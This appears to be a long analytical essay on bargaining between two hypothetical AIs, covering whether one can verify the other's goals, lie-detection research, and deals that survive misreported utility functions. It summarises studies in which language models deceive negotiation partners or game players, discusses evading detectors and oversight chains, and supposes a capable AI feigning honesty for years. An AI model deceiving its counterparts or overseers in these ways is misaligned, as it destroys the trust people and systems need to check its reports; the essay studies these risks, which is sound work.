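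Even if A could read B's network perfectly, it would learn only what B wants now, unless the network also contained traces of an earlier change. Minder's comparison requires the model from before the fine-tuning, which A would have to get from B's history. Better methods of reading networks could therefore replace much of the training data in the record, but A would still need at least the earlier versions of B.

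### The price of openness

If B shares its training history with A, it might expose weaknesses that A could exploit in a fight. A full history also contains the methods that made B capable, which A could copy.

Suppose that war would leave A and B with a utility of 0.4 each, while an honest merger would give them 0.8 each. B opens its records to prove that it has never changed its goals. A also learns from them how to defeat B, and the expected result of a war becomes 0.7 for A and 0.1 for B. If the two bargain from this new disagreement point, A also gets nearly a fifth of the energy, and B's utility falls to 0.65. B could have expected the same utility from the strategyproof rule that offers a randomly chosen swap, which requires no inspection.

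Conditional disclosure would solve this if A could bind itself in advance to ignore what it learned about B's weaknesses. Otherwise B has to limit what A sees. Choi and colleagues suggest running their checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection. A would receive only hashes of the data and weights, and the full versions would never leave the cluster. The cluster could report whether B's record passed the checks and what its original values for matter and energy were. Both sides would have to inspect the hardware carefully, since a hidden transmitter or a flaw known to only one of them would make the cluster untrustworthy.

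Zero-knowledge proofs could make the cluster unnecessary for some questions. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a developer could privately compute any function of its data or model that an auditor asks for, and release the answer with a proof of correctness. If A had a reliable test for goals, B could prove the result without showing its weights. But the paper also notes that proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret. For two AIs that might fight, the procedure could be one of their most valuable secrets.

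A neutral arbitrator could also check the AIs' goals. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a hypothetical one that several AIs build together, with far more computing power than any of them and no goals of its own. It would examine each AI and report whether that AI's promises were sincere. Because all the AIs would watch the construction, none could secretly bias the result. The arbitrator could examine B's entire history and tell A only what B originally wanted.

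Such a system would take a lot of resources, and it would have to keep growing as the AIs it judged became more capable. In the matter-and-energy example, it could raise each agent's expected utility only from 0.65 to 0.8, so neither should give up more than 0.15 in utility for it. The system would be easier to justify if many AIs shared it. The post also suggests that they might need it only until they had made most of their valuable agreements.

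## Whether detecting lies can keep pace with telling them

As A becomes more capable, it gets better at examining B's code, training history and internal activity, but a more capable B also gets better at defeating the examination. In a 2017 discussion on LessWrong, one contributor argued that two agents will find it harder to prove their values to each other as they become more advanced. Each could fake its source code, so each would always suspect the other of cheating. The contributor had once concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents would go to war.

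A commenter on Dai's 2019 post about coordination between AIs argued that to avoid war, AIs would have to agree not only on who would win, as others had suggested, but also on how much each side would lose by fighting. The commenter wrote that people try to deceive each other about these losses, and that it wasn't clear that the ability to detect deception grows faster with intelligence than the ability to deceive.

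### What the objection has to assume

The 2017 argument has five steps:

1. B can get a better deal by misreporting its utility function if A believes the report.
2. A catches a false report with some probability q, which depends on A's skill at detecting lies and B's skill at telling them.
3. As both agents become more capable, q falls.
4. Once q is low enough, B gains by lying.
5. A knows this and can't trust B's report, so the two don't merge.

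The 2019 comment says only that q may not rise, not that step 3 holds. If q stays the same, two agents that can verify each other's goals well enough now could still do so when both are far more capable. Even a falling q does no harm until it is low enough for an agent to gain by lying.

That level can be quite low. In the matter-and-energy example, B gets a utility of 0.8 from honesty and about 0.87 from its best lie about how much it values each resource. If A refused to deal with B after catching it lying, B would get nothing, so it would gain from lying only if q were below about 8%. B might doubt that A would really refuse, because A gets 0.51 even from the dishonest deal. A could more credibly fall back on the strategyproof rule that offers a randomly chosen swap, under which each agent gets 0.65. B would then gain from lying if q were below about a third.

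Some people expect q to keep falling. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes an arms race in which every countermeasure selects for subtler deception. But subtler deception also selects for better detectors, so an arms race doesn't by itself show whether detection will keep up.

### Honest agents, impostors and the price of checking

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, studies a similar race among people. Some have a conscience and others cheat whenever they gain by it. They meet in pairs and can start a joint venture in which nobody can punish a cheat. 鵜野 (2021), in *道徳的情操は経済的選好の限界を越えられるか*, a Japanese review of the model, gives an example equivalent to the following. Two honest partners earn 3 each, and two cheats earn 2 each. If a cheat has an honest partner, the cheat earns 4 and the partner earns 1. Anyone can instead choose a limited venture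 that requires no trust and pays 2.

Honest people give off a signal, such as a blush or a tone of voice, that cheats can imitate only imperfectly. In the example, honest people's signals range from 1 to 5 and cheats' from 0 to 4. About 14% of honest people have a signal above 4, which no cheat can produce. Reading other people's signals reduces a person's payoff by 0.25.

A few honest newcomers can do well among cheats. Those with signals above 4 read signals to find each other and earn 2.75 after a deduction for doing so, while everyone else earns 2. When almost everyone is honest, however, reading signals isn't worthwhile. If h is the share of honest people, an honest person who trusts everyone earns 3h + (1 − h), which reaches 2.75 when h is 0.875. Above that point nobody checks, and cheats earn more than honest people, so the share of cheats grows. The two groups end up coexisting, with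 an honest share between about 0.48 and 0.63.

If reading signals took less from people's payoffs, they would keep checking until more of the population was honest. If it took only 0.05, they would stop checking only when 97.5% was honest. But if cheats became better mimics and could produce signals up to 5, honest newcomers could no longer prove themselves in a population of cheats. If the two groups' signals became identical, reading them would be pointless. Cheats would then multiply until about half the population was dishonest, and honest people would stop risking the full venture. So if mimicry and detection both get easier, trust in the model could rise or fall, depending on which changes more.

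A formula in Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, makes this trade-off explicit. An investigator meets people who claim to belong to a favoured group, and some of them are impostors. A check costs the investigator d and exposes an impostor with probability 1 − p. Each impostor who gets through costs the investigator l. If it pays to check some claims but not all of them, the share of impostors among the claimants is

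d / (l × (1 − p))

With more impostors, the investigator would check everyone, and with fewer, nobody. How much the impostors stand to gain doesn't affect the result.

Suppose that A meets many agents like B. Catching a lie raises A's utility by about 0.14, because the swap rule then gives it 0.65 instead of 0.51. If each check lowers A's utility by 0.01 and exposes half of all lies, about one report in seven is false. That share stays the same if the loss from checking and the chance of exposure both halve. But if the loss halves and a check exposes only 5% of lies, the formula gives 71%. If fewer than 71% of agents would lie when nobody was checking, A stops checking, and every agent that gains by lying does so.

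Some lying persists in Fearon's middle case because the investigator decides each time whether a check is worthwhile, and would stop checking if everyone were honest. Two AIs that plan to merge could avoid this by making the check a fixed step of the merger. Lying would then be unprofitable as long as q stayed above the levels calculated earlier.

### Language models that bargain over a private price

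In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) tested how language models lie about the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. These limits are much simpler than a utility function. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's limit was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's between $2.10 and $3.00, so a deal was always worthwhile. The two sides had up to six rounds, and in each round both named a price and sent a message. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices.

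Five models bargained against copies of themselves, 80 times in each of four conditions: both sides knew both price limits, only the buyer did, only the seller did, or each side knew only its own. GPT-5.2, one of the five models, rated from 0 to 4 how honest the informed side was about its limit and how readily the uninformed side believed it. When only one side knew both limits, honesty averaged between 1.01 and 1.26 and credulity between 2.25 and 2.69. According to GPT-5.2, the models regularly made misleading claims but rarely told outright lies. The outright lies included one by a Claude Opus 4.7 seller, which claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one.

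Surprisingly, the uninformed side got the better deal. When a Claude Sonnet 4.6 buyer didn't know the seller's limit, it took 70% of the gains from trade, even though the seller knew both limits and misled it. Uninformed agents made opening offers beyond the other side's true limit in about two thirds of trials, so their ignorance had the same effect as committing to a hard line. Informed agents conceded more to them than to opponents who were also informed. Being easy to mislead therefore did these models little harm, because their counterparts failed to exploit it.

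Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. Training it as a buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the gains from trade, and training it as a seller raised them by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. The model also became less honest, by 0.35 points as a buyer and by up to 0.72 as a seller, although its reward did not mention honesty. It did not become correspondingly more suspicious, and when neither side knew the other's limit, the trained buyer was slightly more credulous than before. A model trained to play both roles against itself closed fewer deals and reduced the total gains.

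These results somewhat support step 3, since the pressure to bargain better increased deception without increasing suspicion. But the trained model was small and did no step-by-step reasoning, and the five untrained models had similar scores whatever their size. The bargainers also had no way to check claims, so the experiment measured how much they trusted each other's claims, not how well they could verify them. A price limit, like a disagreement point, is a single number that determines when a bargainer walks away. How well a model hides that number may not predict how well it hides a whole utility function.

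### Spotting deceptive offers in Diplomacy

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, looked for lies in negotiations where the listener could compare an offer with the speaker's interests. They used Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously. Their detector relies on the value function of CICERO, an AI that plays Diplomacy about as well as people do. The value function estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves. The detector translates a proposal into moves and calculates three quantities:

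- **Bait:** how much the listener would gain by accepting if the speaker kept its word.
- **Switch:** how much the listener would lose if it accepted and the speaker then broke its word.
- **Edge:** how much the speaker would gain if the listener accepted and the speaker followed its own plan.

A small neural network combines these numbers with the wording of the message. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. The network caught 19 of the lies and wrongly flagged one honest message. A language model with eight billion parameters caught 55% of the lies, but it flagged nearly half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of those were lies. In a second set of games, which included CICERO as a player, human reviewers confirmed 73% of the small network's flags.

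Most of the lies the detector missed contained no clear proposal, so the value function had nothing to evaluate. When people corrected the translations into moves by hand, the share of lies the detector caught rose only from 24% to 30%.

The detector can identify offers that are too good to be true because every player is known to want to win territory. In a merger, A doesn't know what B wants. A could still use the method to test a proposed utility function by checking whether B's past offers make sense for an agent with those goals. If B had repeatedly given up a lot of energy for a little matter, that would support its claim to value matter highly. But those offers would be weak evidence if B had expected the merger and made them to support that claim.

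### Whether ability favours the liar or the detector

*WOLF* (2025) summarizes several early experiments with games in which models lied convincingly but were poor at noticing lies. *Lies We Can See* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that stronger models deceived better because they argued more persuasively. In *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026), Kao, Vats and Davis tested an automated detector on Mafia, a party game in which hidden killers try to keep the other players from voting them out. The detector was worse at finding the killers in 35 games between GPT-4o agents than in 28 games between humans.

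None of those results shows how fast the two skills grow relative to each other. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this by giving each model separate ratings as a deceiver and as a detector. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the probability that the detector wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((deceiver's rating − detector's rating) / 400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Step 3 requires the deceiver's rating to rise faster with general ability than the detector's. In Mafia games with one killer and five villagers, both ratings rose, but the detector's rose faster. If that continued, two equally capable agents would get better at catching each other's lies as both improved.

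Debate gave a similar result. Two models argued for different answers to a question, and a third judged which was right. On three of four sets of questions, more capable models were better judges, while their ratings as debaters stayed about the same. Engels and colleagues expected the debater ratings to stay flat because debaters argue against each other. In a coding task, however, general ability helped the deceiver more than the detector.

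To win, villagers must spot lies, persuade each other and outnumber the killer. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) used a smaller game to separate these skills. A detective who knows the killer's identity reveals it, the killer denies it, and one villager decides whom to believe. Ten models played 14,000 games. The best villager was Grok 3 Mini, a small model that voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a leading model at the time, scored 50.6%, about chance. The ability to detect lies evidently doesn't come automatically with general ability, at least among models from 2025 and earlier, which are much weaker than today's.

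A checker with access to B's network can examine B's internal activity instead of relying on its words. That activity could serve as the blush in Frank's model, if B can't fully control it. Boxo, Yoo and Socha (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained probes to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was arguing for a wrong answer to a factual question. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but their accuracy was 70–80% on models with more than seven billion and over 90% on versions trained to reason. At these sizes, deception was easier to detect in larger models, but they also seemed to represent it in more ways, with about 20 separate directions in the activity of one three-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in a 14-billion-parameter one. A probe that tracks one of these directions might miss a lie that shows up in another.

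Probes also need examples of lies to learn from. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes can detect deception that a model doesn't put into words. Part of its data comes from Among Us, another game with hidden impostors, played by seven models. A judge compared each public statement with what the player knew. Ordinary crew members rarely lied, so the researchers produced all 1,616 examples of crew lies by instructing a model to assert a particular falsehood. They left out statements that the judge found misleading but not false. Yet in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a study of the same game, vague or misleading statements made up more than 90% of the deception and outright falsehoods about 2%.

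In all these experiments the researchers know the truth, either a player's role or the answer to a question, so they can mark statements as lies. They don't know an agent's true utility function in the same way. A probe that reacts when B lies about being an impostor might not react when B falsely says it values matter at 0.6. No lie detector would help if B had altered its goals before the talks and then reported them truthfully.

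Being able to deceive is also different from being inclined to. *Four Bridges* (2026) tested recent models in a game where only one agent knows which room is deadly. That agent deceived the others in 6% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and in every run with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Rates varied widely even among models from the same developer. Distrust also has a drawback, since some uninformed agents voiced scepticism about honest warnings. A game that rewards deception doesn't show how these models would behave in a merger, but the range suggests that highly capable agents may differ greatly in honesty.

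### The checker's advantages

If B hands over its weights, A can run thousands of copies of B in different situations and erase what each has learned before the next test, which no human interrogator can do. Suppose each test has a 5% chance of exposing a lie. If the tests were independent, running 45 of them would give A a 90% chance of exposing it.

Tests on copies of one network aren't independent, however. If B's way of hiding its goals works in one test, it will probably work in similar ones. False alarms also accumulate. If each test has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing an honest agent, 45 independent tests would have a 36% chance of accusing it at least once, so A should require several failures before concluding that B lied. All this assumes that A has the real B, not a substitute with faked code.

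A can also choose its tests after B has committed to a fixed set of weights. A then needs only one test that works, so B must be ready for every test A might use. B can practise on its own imitations of A's tests, but it has to guess how A will think. A's advantage shrinks if few kinds of test exist or if A's choices are predictable.

An honest B would want to help. Costa and Vicente's game shows how much help can matter. They found that the killer's chance p of winning fits the formula

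log(p / (1 − p)) = v × (m − d)

where m is the killer's skill at deceiving, d the detective's skill at getting the truth across, and v the villager's sensitivity to the difference. With v at 1 and m one point above d, the killer wins 73% of the time. If the detective improves by two points, that falls to 27%, even though neither the killer nor the villager has changed. Some models wasted this advantage. The detective played by Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 70% of games, while the one played by GPT-5 Mini almost always did so in the first round.

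A merger has no detective to contradict B, so an honest B can only supply evidence that a liar would find hard to imitate. As with unravelling, A may then become suspicious of an agent that could easily supply such evidence but doesn't. But B also chooses what to show. One LessWrong contributor warned that an AI could be exploited if it trusted others to expose their code honestly, because they might pick the parts that would influence it most. B's help is therefore more useful to A if A decides what B has to explain.

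A can also look for contradictions in what B says and does. This works well against a person who must invent details on the spot, but less well against a false utility function, which can be as simple as a true one. If B reports its value for matter as 0.6 instead of 0.2, it can calculate a consistent answer to any question about dividing matter and energy. B will find it harder to keep the lie consistent with everything else A can see, such as B's past trades, its plans and the internal activity that drives its choices. Players in Among Us avoided this difficulty by being vague. B has less room to be vague in a merger, because the successor needs exact values and A can insist on them.

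A also doesn't have to catch most lies. The next table uses the error rates of the two Diplomacy detectors to show B's expected utility in the matter-and-energy example, both when B is honest and when it tells its best lie about the two resources.

| Detector | A's response to a flag | Honest B | Lying B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value function | No deal | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Language model | No deal | 0.44 | 0.39 |
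| Value function | Random-swap rule | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Language model | Random-swap rule | 0.73 | 0.75 |

If a flag ends the talks, either detector makes honesty the better choice, but false flags from the language model prevent nearly half of all honest deals. With the value-function detector, an honest B loses almost nothing, although three quarters of the lies go undetected. Under the milder response, B does better by lying, whichever detector A uses. B could offset that advantage by placing a deposit under joint control, which it would forfeit if A's detector flagged its report. With the value-function detector, a deposit worth 0.1 to B would be just enough to make honesty the better choice.

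These error rates come from human lies about moves in a board game, and an AI that knew how the detector worked would probably get past it more often. The example shows only that a check can deter lying even if it misses most lies, as long as it rarely accuses honest agents and the penalty is large enough. B must also have something left to lose, because an agent that expected to be destroyed without a deal might lie whatever the penalty.

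### When one agent is much more capable

Both forum versions of the objection concern agents that improve together. If B is far more capable than A, A's prospects are much worse. Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker overseer would succeed against a deceiver 400 points above it in general ability, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about ten times out of eleven. They assumed the overseer could use a chain of models, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. The estimated success rate was 13.5% in Mafia and 51.7% in debate. Every check in the chain has to succeed, so three checks that each work 80% of the time all succeed only about half the time.

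Debate did best because the judge hears two strong models try to expose each other's mistakes. If A is weak, it could try to recreate this by training a copy of B to argue that the original is lying. But Engels and colleagues warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, and two copies of B could have the motive and ability to do so.

Greater ability also helps B decide what lie to tell. If B understands A's network, it can find out how much A values matter and claim to value it slightly less. Miceli-Barone and colleagues saw a mild version of this mismatch in ability when a seller trained for profit faced an untrained buyer. With one training method, the average price rose above the most the buyer was willing to pay, so the buyer lost money on average.

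A might still accept a report that it can't check well. A gets 0.8 from an honest deal, 0.51 if B tells its best lie about the two resources, and 0.65 under the random-swap rule. Accepting the report is therefore better for A than using the rule if A thinks the chance of an undetected lie is below about half. If B could instead tell an Armstrong-style lie that left A with almost nothing, that chance would have to be below about 19%. A can therefore protect itself by limiting the kinds of utility function B may report, even if it can't tell which reports are true.

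This calculation depends on how likely A thinks B is to lie. If B is sure to lie whenever lying would benefit it, A should use the rule. If A has good reason to think B is honest, as it might with some of the models in *Four Bridges*, it can take the risk. But a capable B that expected to benefit from a merger could behave honestly for years to earn A's trust.

An honest but much more capable B also loses from A's distrust, because it gets 0.65 under the rule instead of 0.8. It would therefore have reason to sacrifice up to 0.15 in utility to make its goals easier for A to check, for instance by adopting a simpler design. One LessWrong contributor expected designed minds to have much cleaner and more comprehensible internals than human minds. Nobody has yet shown that an agent can be far more capable than its checker and still be simple enough for the checker to understand.

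## Deals that do not depend on knowing the other's true goals

A may be unsure what B wants even after checking B's code, training history and internal activity, and B may refuse some of these checks. The two agents can still look for deals that would leave A reasonably well off even if B was lying about its goals.

Armstrong suggests four responses to the problem in *Lying in negotiations*:

1. Use only bargaining rules that are hard to exploit.
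2. Find out what the partner really values, from its code, history and reactions.
3. Hide one's own utility function.
4. Deal with many partners at once.

Armstrong calls relying on rules that are hard to exploit "the counsel of despair", because it gives up most of the gains from trade. Random dictatorship, for example, gives A and B 0.5 each instead of 0.8. But A could trade freely with agents whose goals are easy to discover and use these rules only with everyone else.

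Hiding one's goals discourages lying because a liar that doesn't know the other side's preferences may exaggerate too much. Suppose B knows that A prefers matter to energy, but thinks A's value for matter is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.5 to 1. Both submit sealed reports, and the Nash solution determines the deal. If B is honest, it gets 0.8. If it claims to value matter at 0.6, its expected utility falls to about 0.70, and bigger claims reduce it further.

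However, an extreme lie can work even if B knows nothing about A's tastes. B could claim that it would accept only a division that leaves A 1% of each resource, and that every other division is 98 times as bad as that one is good. The Nash solution would then be B's division, which is worth 0.01 to A whatever A's tastes are. To protect itself, A would have to restrict what B may report, or hide how well it could do without a deal so that B can't tell which demands A would refuse.

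If A hides its goals, it may also be unable to inspect B, since B may open its code only if A does the same. The agents could reduce this problem by committing to their reports before the inspections begin.

A gets similar protection when B deals with many partners, because a false utility function that exploits one partner may backfire with another. If B had to give the same report to many partners whose values for matter were spread evenly from 0.5 to 1, it would again do best on average by being honest. A commenter on the post added that partners who deal repeatedly can punish a liar later. An agent that merges with one partner and shuts down escapes both pressures, whereas agents that stay separate can keep dealing with each other and with others.

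Armstrong hoped that these two remedies might lead to a single best bargaining rule, one that rewards lying least and captures the most gains for agents that don't know each other's goals. He doesn't identify such a rule in the post.

### Dividing the resources instead of merging

If A and B each take half of every resource, each gets 0.5 whatever either one claims. A doesn't need to know what B wants, and no successor pursues goals that B made up.

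Voluntary swaps could then recover the rest of the gains. If A gives its half of the energy for B's half of the matter, each gets 0.8, the same as in an honest merger. But A would gain at any rate above a quarter of a unit of matter per unit of energy, and B would gain at any rate below four units, so they have a wide range of rates to bargain over.

Suppose B claims to value matter at 0.6 and energy at 0.4. A unit of energy then seems to be worth only two thirds of a unit of matter to B. If A accepts that rate, it exchanges its half unit of energy for a third of a unit of matter. A's utility is 0.67 and B's is 0.83, the same as if B had told this lie in a merger. Haggling therefore brings back the incentive to misreport. If both sides bluff, they may also miss a swap that would benefit them both, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's buyer and seller sometimes do.

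The even split still protects A better than a merger does, because A can refuse every swap and keep a utility of at least 0.5, whatever lies the other agent tells. In a merger, the most extreme lies leave A with almost nothing.

The agents could avoid haggling by fixing the rate before either says anything about its tastes. A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that sellers often do something similar when they set a price without reference to the buyer's utility function. At a rate of one for one, A and B would both accept, and each would get 0.8. But this rate works well only because A and B have mirror-image tastes. If B really valued matter at 0.6, it would refuse to swap at one for one, although both agents would gain at a rate of one half. Another commenter replied that sellers adjust their prices based on how much people buy. This gives buyers a reason to hold back, which brings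 back the haggling.

Dividing the resources also leaves both agents in existence, and each has to keep guarding its share. A split doesn't suit goals like those of Dai's paperclip and staple maximisers, which each need most of the universe. A strong agent may also reject an even split because it expects to win more by fighting.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Under a policy from the LessWrong discussion of altered goals, A accepts an unfair demand just rarely enough that B expects to gain less by making it than by offering a fair deal. A then loses fewer deals with agents that honestly disagree about what is fair than it would by refusing every unfair offer. Suppose A thinks a fair deal would give each side a gain of 10 over having no deal, and B insists on a deal that gives B 15 and A 4. A should accept with a probability just under two thirds, so that B expects to gain slightly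 less than 15 × ⅔ = 10.

The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In its example, two programs play four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. The first program demands a plan that gives it 14 and the second 9. Yudkowsky argues that the second should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because programs that can read its code would otherwise offer it nothing better. But the second can safely accept a plan that gives it 10 and the first 11. The first may consider this plan fair, but it gains nothing by insisting on it, since it would have got 12 from full cooperation.

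In the comments, Armstrong proposed giving each side what the other considers fair for it. If the first program thinks 12 each is fair, and the second thinks 11 for the first and 13 for itself is fair, the first gets 11 and the second gets 12. This wastes less, but a program could then lower its opponent's payoff at no loss to itself, and could easily threaten to do so. Yudkowsky's version gives up some value so that a program can't profit from an unreasonable idea of fairness.

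To apply the rule with probabilities, A has to estimate the ratio of B's gain from the fair deal to B's gain from the deal it demands. The units of B's utility don't matter, because they cancel in the ratio. If B convinces A that the demanded deal is worth only 10 to B, A will consider the demand fair and accept it outright, and B will get 15.

The same thing can happen with matter and energy. Suppose B demands all the energy and a sixth of the matter. This is worth 0.83 to B, compared with 0.8 from the fair deal. If A knew B's true utility function, it would accept only about 96% of the time, so B would gain nothing. But if A believes that B values matter at 0.6, the demand matches the Nash solution, and A always accepts.

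One participant replied that some pattern of refusals will discourage unfair offers, whatever probabilities A assigns to B's possible utility functions. That is true, but A may have to refuse more offers than it would if it knew B's utility function. If A can't tell whether an offer gives B 12 or 15, it has to accept less than two thirds of the time to deter a demand for 15, although an acceptance rate of up to 83% would deter a demand for 12.

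The rule also assumes that B adjusts its demand to A's policy. A critic of this kind of proposal pointed out that B may have committed to its demand before learning how A would respond, hoping that A would give in. In the first example, the chance that both get nothing would then be more than a third, and for two AIs that could mean war.

### Replacing a war with a smaller one

A LessWrong contributor proposed a way for rational agents to avoid most of the destruction of war. Two AIs close to war could agree to simulate it, or to fight a real one over 1% of the universe, and bind themselves to accept the result.

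Fighting a small war in place of a large one can work even when the agents disagree about who would win. In Goldstein's example of a war that destroys a fifth of the resources, each side expects to get 56% of the total if both believe they have a 70% chance of winning. If they fight over only 1% of the resources, they destroy 0.2% of the total. If the winner then takes everything left, each side expects about 70% (0.7 × 0.998). Both prefer the small war, and neither has to reveal what it wants the resources for.

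The loser of the contest must be unable to start the larger war afterwards. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* describes the same problem for two countries that draw lots for an indivisible holy site, where the losing country has no reason to concede unless something binds it to the result. The AIs could place their resources under joint control before the contest, as they would in a merger.

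The test may also fail to show an agent's hidden strength. Suppose A has a secret plan to disable all of B's power supplies at once. The plan would give A a 90% chance of winning a full war but no advantage in the small war used as the test, where its chance is 50%. A expects 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 from the full war and about 0.5 from the small one, so it refuses the test. If the plan also worked on a small scale, A would have a strong reason to use it in the test, because the whole prize would depend on the result. The objection therefore applies only to strengths that a small war can't reproduce.

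A simulation could include the plan, but A would have to reveal it to whoever runs the simulation. For such secrets, Clifton suggests conditional disclosure, followed by a lottery in which each side's odds match its chance of winning the war. Deception is also easier in a simulation than in a real contest. One forum participant gave dummy missiles as an example of bluffing. They could improve A's odds in a simulation based on the forces A reports, but they would be useless in a real fight.

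Awarding everything to the winner also loses the gains from trade. If the odds are even, A and B would each expect only about 0.5, as under random dictatorship. They would do better to use the contest to estimate each side's strength, divide the resources accordingly, and then swap.

### Limiting the damage when demands clash

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents behave that leaves everyone at least as well off as they would be without it, however they would otherwise have behaved. One example is replacing a war with a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning as the war would have. Many such improvements usually exist, so the parties can disagree about which to adopt. One side might accept only a lottery with the war's odds, while the other insists on a fair coin.

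*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution for agents that bargain through programs that read each other's code. In its example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree, both owners get 0. Each assistant might insist on its owner's favourite slot, expecting the other to give way, and then no meeting takes place.

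DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage to whatever bargaining programs the agents would have used anyway:

1. The programs work out what their default strategies would lead to.
2. If the result is Pareto-optimal, they carry it out.
3. If not, each program names a set of outcomes that it would accept instead. Every outcome in the set must be at least as good for both sides as the default result, and the set can depend on the other program.
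4. If the two sets overlap, a shared selection rule picks the outcome, choosing one that no other outcome in the overlap improves on for both sides. If they don't overlap, the default result stands.

Programs are more likely to agree if they name a set of outcomes instead of a single one. Making the set depend on the other program also matters, because if an assistant always offered the third slot, the selection rule might choose it even when the other assistant would have accepted the first assistant's favourite.

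The procedure guarantees each player at least its lowest payoff among the Pareto-optimal outcomes. DiGiovanni and colleagues call this pair of payoffs the Pareto meet minimum. In the scheduling game, only the first two slots are Pareto-optimal. Each owner's lowest payoff from those slots is 1, so the procedure guarantees each owner 1 instead of 0.

The proof shows that a program loses nothing by widening its set to include outcomes that raise the other player's payoff to this minimum but no higher. The other player gets no more than it would from its least favourite efficient outcome, so it has no new reason to bargain harder. If the program offered more, the other player might reject the program's favourite outcomes in the hope of getting the more generous offer. When both programs widen their sets this far, the sets overlap at outcomes that meet the guarantee. DiGiovanni and colleagues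 also show that, under some beliefs, players have no reason to go beyond this guarantee.

The guarantee holds only if the players choose their programs independently, can verify each other's programs, believe that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and know everyone's payoffs. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, expect that conditional disclosure can remove the last requirement, but B would then have to disclose its true utility function in a form that A could verify. The method protects A if A misjudges how hard B will bargain, but not if B lies about its goals. For instance, if B pretends that war would hardly hurt it, a compromise that would benefit both may not look like an improvement for B.

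The guarantee also gives each agent only what it would get from the Pareto-optimal deal that is worst for it. In the matter-and-energy example, giving everything to either agent is Pareto-optimal and leaves the other with 0, so the guarantee is 0 for both, the same as having no deal. The guarantee would help much more if a war could leave each agent at −1 by destroying other things it cares about. Macé and colleagues give the example of mutually assured destruction, which the procedure would prevent if both sides would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated. The agents could also raise the guarantee to 0.25 by first agreeing that each must end up with at least a quarter of each resource.

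Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, look for agreements that work whatever the players expect of each other. They note that players may lie about these expectations, for instance by claiming to be sure that the other side will back down. One of their examples is a version of Chicken, a game in which each player can dare or swerve, and both suffer badly if both dare. The players agree to make the same choices in a symbolic game, whose result determines what they actually do and what they pay each other. Each cell of the table gives the first player's payoff, then the second's.

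| Choices | Original game | Symbolic game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This only rescales the payoffs, so the players should choose as they would have in the original game, and no result is worse for either of them. The gains come from an option that the second player would never normally choose because it gives the first player 8 and the second 0, but the first player can pay back some of the 8. Sauerberg and Oesterheld find that allowing payments makes such improvements much more common in random games. But the players have to calculate the new payoffs from the old ones, so a false utility function could still spoil the agreement.

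Another kind of safe Pareto improvement gives an agent a surrogate goal, an extra aim that exists to attract threats. In Clifton's example, an AI might care about preventing people from simulating clouds, and respond to threats to simulate them exactly as it would to threats against its owner. If a threatener carries out such a threat, nobody suffers real harm. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) applies the idea to language models and notes that a surrogate goal doesn't harm the threatener but has to be credible.

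Surrogate goals conflict with the rule that agents should ignore any goal a bargaining partner adopted for strategic reasons. An agent that strictly followed the rule would disregard the surrogate goal and threaten what the other side really values. It would need to make an exception for goal changes that leave it no worse off.

### Checks that catch only some lies

A check can be useful without revealing B's exact goals. Suppose it exposes any report that differs from B's true value for matter by more than 0.25. B's true value is 0.2, so B can claim up to 0.45 without being exposed. Under the Nash solution, no claim of 0.5 or less changes the deal if A is honest, so this crude check is enough to give both agents 0.8. It would not stop an agent with a true value of 0.4, which could claim up to 0.65 and gain by it.

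Economists use the term partial verification for settings where each type of agent can pass itself off as some other types but not all. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont introduced the idea to mechanism design in 1986. A typical case in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014) is a worker who can pretend to be slower than they are, but not faster. *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money* (2018) studies when such limits can replace the payments that many rules need to keep agents honest, which would be useful to AIs that have no shared currency.

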